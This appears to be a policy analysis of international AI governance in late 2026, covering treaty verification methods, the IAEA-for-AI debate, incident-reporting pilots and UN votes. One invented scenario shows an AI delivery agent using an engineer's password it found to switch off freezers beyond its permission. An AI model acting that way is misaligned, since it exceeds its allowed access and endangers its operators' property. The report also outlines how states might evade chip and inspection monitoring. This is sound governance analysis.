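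The number of large sites is manageable, however. In 2023, an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide were above 10 megawatts. An agency that made as many field visits as the IAEA did in 2025 could visit each of them at least twice a year. The number of data centres has certainly grown since 2023, though, and inspectors would need more skills to check software than to check serial numbers.

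### Methods for checking what the chips do

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into checking what a state has declared and making sure that it has not left anything out. They drew on 18 interviews with experts and describe six ways to do it, which they call layers because each should eventually be able to catch a cheat even if the others fail:

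- *Security features inside the chips.* The chip itself keeps a protected record of what it has run. This would give the most detail, but the inspecting country has to trust whoever designed and made the chip.
- *Taps on the network between chips.* A device that both sides have examined copies the traffic, and software checks whether it fits the declared work.
- *Sensors, such as power meters.* Inspectors compare the electricity used with the declared work, then repeat a small part of that work on a separate computer to see whether they get the same result.
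- *Whistleblower programmes.* Staff who know of a violation can report it safely.
- *Interviews.* Inspectors question engineers separately and look for contradictions.
- *National intelligence.* Spies and intercepted communications can reveal what a government has hidden.

The last three layers need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A government that can jail an engineer's family will have fewer whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

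Ansari reached a similar result after rating 20 hardware methods. The methods a treaty needs most, such as chips that count their own operations, are the least mature. He cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide use, so they would be common between 2032 and 2034 if work began now. An AI convention that moved at the pace of the climate treaties would adopt its first protocol at about the same time, so the technology need not delay the diplomacy. But somebody has to fund the work before a treaty requires the chips, and Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may have spread to more companies and countries by then, which would make tracking harder.

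Some tools already work when the operator cooperates. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that on-site inspectors can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. This seems right for a small number of very large sites, but it requires a good deal of political will. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that American officials or accredited auditors check serial numbers in foreign data centres, but warns that people can fake an inspection. It cites the indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips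 to China.

Other proposals each solve one part of the problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world. This avoids fitting a device to every chip but does not cover computers that a state has not declared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) deals with limits on new algorithms and training data. Inspectors could check, for instance, whether a company had trained its model on AI-written text that the agreement prohibited. A violator could still do the research in a small secret data centre but could not openly use the result in a large one.

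Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI version of each of 24 IAEA tools. Krawec rated a public database of news, company announcements, patents and chip shipments as highly feasible, because researchers could build one without anybody's permission. Fuller voluntary reports by companies were rated moderately feasible. A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, the counterpart of a nuclear inventory, was rated low for now, because no institution has the power to demand it. That obstacle is political, and a protocol could remove it by giving an institution that power.

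Each of these methods exposes commercially sensitive information. A serial-number check reveals how many chips a company has and roughly what it can train. Network taps and repeated training steps bring inspectors close to the company's most valuable secrets, which are its code, data and model. The IAEA has a similar problem with centrifuge designs, and it limits routine inspections to agreed points in a plant. But the risk is greater with AI, because a visitor who copies a model has the whole product, while seeing a centrifuge hall is not enough to enrich uranium.

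Baker and colleagues would have machines do most of the inspecting. A guarded computer that both sides trust would analyse the data on the spot and report to the inspectors only whether the data were consistent with the declared work. Nobody has yet built such a computer that neither side can tamper with or use to steal data. A government that learned only "consistent" or "inconsistent" also could not easily judge how serious a violation was, and would have to decide how to respond with very little evidence to show its own parliament.

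### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

In 2023 Guterres and several companies and academics supported an international AI agency similar to the IAEA. More detailed plans followed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) mentions Robinson's 2025 proposal that the United States and China start negotiations at once, so that a first version of the agency could exist by 2028.

Sceptics think the resemblance is superficial. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an AI agency would copy the IAEA's form without the knowledge that makes it work, because nuclear inspectors rely on a material they can measure and AI capabilities have no equivalent. The IAEA also cannot compel a state to cooperate. The permanent members of the Security Council keep nuclear weapons that they deny to others, and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* adds that they can shield themselves and their allies from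 punishment. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and faced only limited consequences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that most analyses stress such limits, and describes a looser alternative in which many overlapping bodies each do part of the work. That is roughly what exists now, and it does not require Washington and Beijing to agree on a single design.

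Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the idea against three common objections. The first is that states agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree on AI. Belfield replies that independent tests can show what a given model is able to do. The second is that software is intangible, to which he replies that developing a frontier model takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy. The third is that the IAEA has failed, which he rejects because most assessments credit it with building consensus on safeguards and spotting violations. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although alliances and American pressure deserve part of the credit. Ansari adds that AI hardware, like the IAEA's easily broken seals, does not have to be tamper-proof as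 long as inspectors can see that someone has tampered with it.

Belfield's point about equipment is convincing for large training runs but much less so for a finished model, which needs far fewer chips to run than to train. His point about tests is only a partial answer, because tests can show that a model can break into a company's network, but two governments may still disagree about whether that is a danger or an advantage.

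Both camps pay too little attention to which countries the IAEA inspects. It does most of its inspection work in countries without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers allow inspections only at sites they choose. An AI agency would have to concentrate on the countries developing the most advanced systems, because inspecting every data centre in Singapore would reveal almost nothing about those systems.

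The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their medium-range land-based missiles is a better precedent for inspection. For thirteen years, American inspectors checked what left a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and their counterparts did the same at one in Utah. Both worked from outside the gates, so neither side had to show the other its production lines. Inspectors could similarly monitor a data centre's external network connection, although someone could still carry a model out on a portable drive. If the United States and China ever accept inspections, they will probably start with each other's largest sites, under their own agreement. In the meantime, a UN institution could set common tests and collect incident reports, which would help countries that have no frontier models.

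## What governments did from October to December 2026

On 28 October 2026, at a meeting to follow up on September's joint declaration, Singapore's prime minister proposed a voluntary trial in which countries would share incident reports. Other governments signed their own pledges and statements that autumn, and the UN Secretary-General asked for a global framework within a year. As of 5 December, there was no public sign of a draft convention on AI or of a resolution to open talks on one.

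### Balakrishnan's compact

Balakrishnan raised the subject again on 15 October at Singapore International Cyber Week, a cyber-security conference. He called for "a new compact" between governments, technology companies and the wider international community, according to *Rules governing tech can’t be monopolised by a handful of powerful states* (Chee, 2026). He named the same three risks as in September, but his examples of misuse were now scams and ransomware.

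He does not seem to have repeated the treaty idea. The headlines and summaries of Chee's report and of CNA's *Small states must have say as world shapes new compact* (2026) mention only the compact, and both quote him asking for "common norms and guardrails". Two news reports are not enough to show that he had dropped the convention, but his example of successful diplomacy had also changed. In September he cited the law of the sea and climate change, which have treaties. By October his example was the UN working group on cyber-security that Singapore chaired from 2021 to 2025, whose norms are voluntary. He was speaking to a cyber-security audience, which may fully explain the change.

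A compact can include companies, whereas normally only states and a few bodies such as the European Union can join a UN convention. Balakrishnan wanted companies involved because their decisions on access, deployment and safeguards have effects far beyond their home countries. A compact's weakness is that companies can usually leave it, as governments can leave the Global Digital Compact. A convention and a compact could work together if the convention obliged states to have models tested and the compact settled how companies would give the testers access.

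He compared today's technology companies with the British and Dutch East India Companies, which raised armies and governed territory, though he said he hoped they were not the same. The British company, which also founded Singapore as a free port, supports a less convenient conclusion than his, because it was the British Parliament that brought it under control, in stages from 1773. Parliament could change the company's legal powers, which the places where it traded could not do. For most frontier AI companies, the nearest equivalent to Parliament is the US Congress, in which Singapore has no vote.

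Some of the companies were willing to work with Singapore directly. According to two related headlines that The Straits Times ran beside Chee's report, OpenAI supported Singapore's call for transparency about AI incidents, and Anthropic had agreed to work with Singapore to evaluate models.

### Wong's incident-reporting pilot

Norway and Finland hosted an online leaders' meeting on 28 October, attended by 22 countries and the European Commission. Wong told them that most of what is known about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although businesses and governments that use the models also see them fail. Many of those failures are near misses that do no damage, so existing reporting rules may not cover them. He proposed a pilot for sharing them, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026),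 and compared it to how the aviation industry learns from near misses.

An invented case shows how the pilot might work. A frozen-food distributor in Singapore uses an AI agent to plan deliveries and cut costs. The agent is allowed to read the cold store's temperatures but not change them. One night it finds an engineer's password in an old log, signs in to the control system and schedules the freezers to switch off for six hours to save electricity. The night manager notices and cancels the shutdown. No food spoils, and the distributor has no obvious reason to tell anyone.

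**Shared categories.** The participating countries would first agree on what to call such an event. One category might be "agent used access that nobody had given it", with a checkbox for near misses. Otherwise Singapore might record one such event as a stolen password, Norway might record another as an AI failure, and nobody would count the two together.

The distributor would then fill in the same agreed form as everyone else, giving the model and version, the agent's task and permissions, what it did, and how long it took somebody to notice. The distributor would leave out the password and perhaps its own name. This may be the hardest step to get right, because a report detailed enough to help other users may also help an attacker.

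A Singaporean agency would send the report to its counterparts through a secure channel. Norway's agency might then ask a fish exporter that uses the same model to search its logs, and learn that the exporter's agent had twice tried something similar. Three cases in two countries would suggest a fault in the model, although the first case alone had looked like an engineer's carelessness. The agencies could warn other users and ask the developer for a fix.

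Wong wanted countries to find out what works and "build confidence before considering a wider framework". They might discover that companies report only trivial cases, or that some of the agencies have nobody who can read the reports.

Wong's pilot does not need permission from the American or Chinese government, because companies in the participating countries already use American and Chinese models and can report what they see. But the pilot would miss failures inside the developers' laboratories, such as those behind the summer's break-ins, unless the developers took part. A distributor that admits a near miss may lose customers. AsiaOne's account mentions no protection for companies that report problems, and no starting date.

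Wong also suggested dividing the work into separate streams, each led by a small group of interested countries from different regions, and building on what already exists. This is nearly the opposite of a framework convention, which starts with many members and few details. The pilot could still help a convention, because a protocol on incident reports would be much easier to draft if a dozen countries had already used the forms for two years.

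More countries were signing September's declaration. About 30 had signed by 2 November, according to Teraz.sk's Slovak news report *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* ("Norway asks the EU to focus on concrete results in AI", 2026).

### Paris, Oslo and San Francisco

In Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and large AI companies made a broader pledge to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*. This was almost certainly the Paris Call for AI Security. Macron said two weeks later that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to access markets.

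Of the ideas leaders raised that autumn, this one would put the most pressure on companies, because a frontier developer that can ignore a declaration would still be reluctant to lose the EU's 450 million consumers. But France cannot close the EU's single market by itself, and Macron's presidency ends in May 2027.

Britain had not signed the declaration that Norway helped to lead, but the two governments signed a separate statement in Oslo on 12 November. The British Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers computing, defence and cooperation on testing between the two countries' AI institutes. The ministers also intend to make international AI rules "more complementary and interoperable". The statement creates no legal rights or obligations. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main subject when it chairs Nordic and Baltic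 cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

The United States was also signing international agreements on AI, but these concerned who controls the supply of the technology. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain, according to The Hitavada's *India, 9 nations sign deal for super intelligence supply chains* (2026). The signatories promised to identify and protect the sensitive technologies and infrastructure behind what the declaration calls "Super Intelligence".

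Singapore had obvious reasons to sign, since it makes semiconductors and needs American chips and models. But it refuses to choose between the United States and China, and it had now joined an American-led technology group without China. If China minds, Singapore becomes a less convincing sponsor for a treaty that needs both countries. Australia and the United Arab Emirates had also signed both this declaration and the one in September, so they evidently see no contradiction.

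China published a "Xiong'an Vision" in October that favours UN-centred regulation of AI and more open-source cooperation for developing countries, according to Mills (2026) in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*. This would extend what Beijing has been saying since 2023. The support for open source also poses a difficulty for any treaty on safeguards, because open models are probably the quickest way to give poorer countries access to AI but are also the hardest to control.

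### Autonomous weapons: 13 years of discussion

On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

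The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with general articles and separate protocols on particular weapons. Balakrishnan suggested a similar structure for AI. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of government experts has been working towards a binding ban on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war.

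In 2023 Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty on these weapons by 2026. In 2026 they agreed to start drafting an agreement. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding one, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Supporters of a treaty got a faster timetable than the United States wanted, but no promise that the agreement would be binding.

This was slow because armies will not easily give up autonomous drones while drones are proving useful in wars in Ukraine and elsewhere, and because the convention's members have to decide by consensus. The framework form was not the cause. In 1995 the same convention's members adopted a protocol banning blinding laser weapons, which armies could easily do without, before those weapons had come into general use.

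An AI convention might move faster than the weapons talks, because the General Assembly can vote and because civilian testing doesn't threaten any army. The talks may therefore be a rather pessimistic guide. They are a better guide to what happens when the countries with the most advanced technology prefer to have no binding rules, and that comparison does apply to frontier AI.

### The Bridgetown summit and the one-year request

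Two days after the Geneva decision, the UN and Barbados held a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, led the summit in person. Macron and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, sent video messages. Smith said that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety" and that it needed to spread more quickly in poorer countries.

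The participants issued a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. The request that Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports from it is for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, broadly the developing countries. The participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, so that every country would have a basic amount of computing power. Mottley said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and Xinhua also reports that they wanted stronger institutions to manage AI risks.

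In reply to questions, Mottley agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government should be able to shut off a company's models in an emergency with a "kill switch", which had to be "a condition of the sale", according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a report from the UN's news service carried by allAfrica.

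Her switch is easier to build than the one Balakrishnan doubted in September, because it would only have to end a customer's access, which a company can do from its own servers. It would not stop an agent attacking the bank from abroad, and a government that relied on the model for hospitals or taxes would hesitate to use it. A country of fewer than 300,000 people also has little bargaining power with a frontier developer. If fifty small states wrote the same condition into their contracts, they might get it without a treaty.

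Guterres told reporters that the summit was calling on states to "begin discussions" on an AI risk management framework. He also asked them to "develop within the next year" a framework with independent and credible oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report. Governments could meet the first request by holding a single meeting, but the second would require them to finish a framework by late November 2027.

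| | Balakrishnan, 26 September | Guterres, 23 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form | A framework convention, as one option to explore | A "principles-based" multilateral framework, with its legal status left open |
| Deadline | None | Within a year |
| Safety content | Tests before deployment, limits on autonomous systems, ways to intervene, human control of nuclear weapons | Shared safety measures and standards, common approaches to testing, basic transparency |
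| Oversight | Perhaps a new institution | Independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models |
| Poorer countries | A meaningful stake in the rules | Support so that every country can apply them |

The two men wanted similar things, but Guterres asked for something governments could plausibly finish in a year. Governments negotiated the non-binding Global Digital Compact in less than six months after its first draft, but they needed more than a year to agree on the text of the climate convention. A treaty by November 2027 is therefore very unlikely, though a set of principles is possible. The timing also fits the UN's calendar, because the second Global Dialogue meets in May 2027 and the review of the Compact begins in September.

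Guterres went further on speed than Balakrishnan, who had told the Assembly that good rules would not slow anyone down. Guterres said AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, that means slowing down whenever safety research falls behind, and the UN's Scientific Panel had found in July that safety research was already behind.

Small states had more reason to welcome Guterres's framework than a treaty limited to safeguards, because he tied the framework to a proposed Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building and to helping every country test whether AI works safely in local conditions. In a brief published the day before, the Scientific Panel had found that AI models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. A laboratory in London testing in English will not detect these problems,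 so countries such as Barbados can contribute to safety testing as well as ask for support.

### The vote in the Second Committee

The General Assembly's Second Committee, in which all member states discuss economic development, approved a draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but it probably took place on the 24th. Vesti (2026), a Russian state news outlet, had the result by 06:31 Moscow time on the 25th, when it was still the previous evening in New York.

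Russia introduced the draft. It would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development and support the work of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, as RAPSI (2026), a Russian legal news agency, also reports. EconoTimes mentions no mandate to negotiate a treaty. After a committee approves a draft, the full Assembly still has to vote on it.

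Most of the objections EconoTimes reports were about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Norway, Japan and Switzerland also voted no.

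Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian diplomat at the UN, described the result as a victory over Western resistance. He said the supporters wanted a digital future without the "diktat" of certain states and corporations, according to Vesti. Cuba made a milder version of the same argument, saying that developing countries need a real part in making AI and its rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue.

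The vote was a bad sign for a convention. The Assembly had created the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote in August 2025, but fifteen months later it split over a text supporting both bodies. Norway and Canada, which had pushed hard for controls on frontier AI in September, voted against the text. Russia's sponsorship is unlikely to have helped, and both countries would probably be more receptive to a draft from Singapore. But that draft would also need support from many of the 79 countries that supported Russia's.

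Still, a divided vote can start treaty talks, as the 2019 vote on cybercrime did. That was also a Russian initiative with 79 votes in favour, and the Assembly adopted the finished treaty without a vote five years later. A sponsor would have to make sure that a simple majority was enough. If the Assembly treated a negotiating mandate as an important question, it would need a two-thirds majority, and a vote of 79 to 57 would fall short of the 91 required.

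As of 5 December 2026, no draft resolution to open talks on an AI convention had become public. Diplomats often circulate drafts privately for weeks, so Singapore may have been approaching possible sponsors. But in the coverage of the October and November meetings, no other government endorsed Singapore's idea by name. Erdogan's call in September for a common legal framework was still the closest another leader had come to supporting it.

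### The next Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. As of 24 November, the UN had not selected his successor, The Express Tribune reported. Guterres said he would advise his successor that controlling AI properly would be necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world".

The General Assembly appoints the UN Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, so the United States and China can each veto any candidate. Candidates therefore have good reason to say little about a binding AI treaty. Hickok and colleagues report that the contest began in April with public question sessions for four candidates, and they consider the choice critical for the future of AI governance.

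They may be expecting a lot from the next Secretary-General, who cannot open treaty negotiations and has no vote in the Assembly. The Secretary-General can, however, call summits, decide how much staff time goes to AI, and propose new members for the Scientific Panel when the current terms end in early 2029. Guterres's successor also inherits four projects he announced in July: a pledge on child safety, a network for building AI skills, the proposed fund, and an initiative on the environmental effects of AI. All four need money from governments, and a new Secretary-General with other priorities could let them lapse.

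The same applies to the one-year request, whose deadline falls within the new Secretary-General's first eleven months in office, while the Assembly is reviewing the Digital Compact. Depending on whether they want a convention, the new Secretary-General could use that review to ask governments for a mandate or let the deadline pass.
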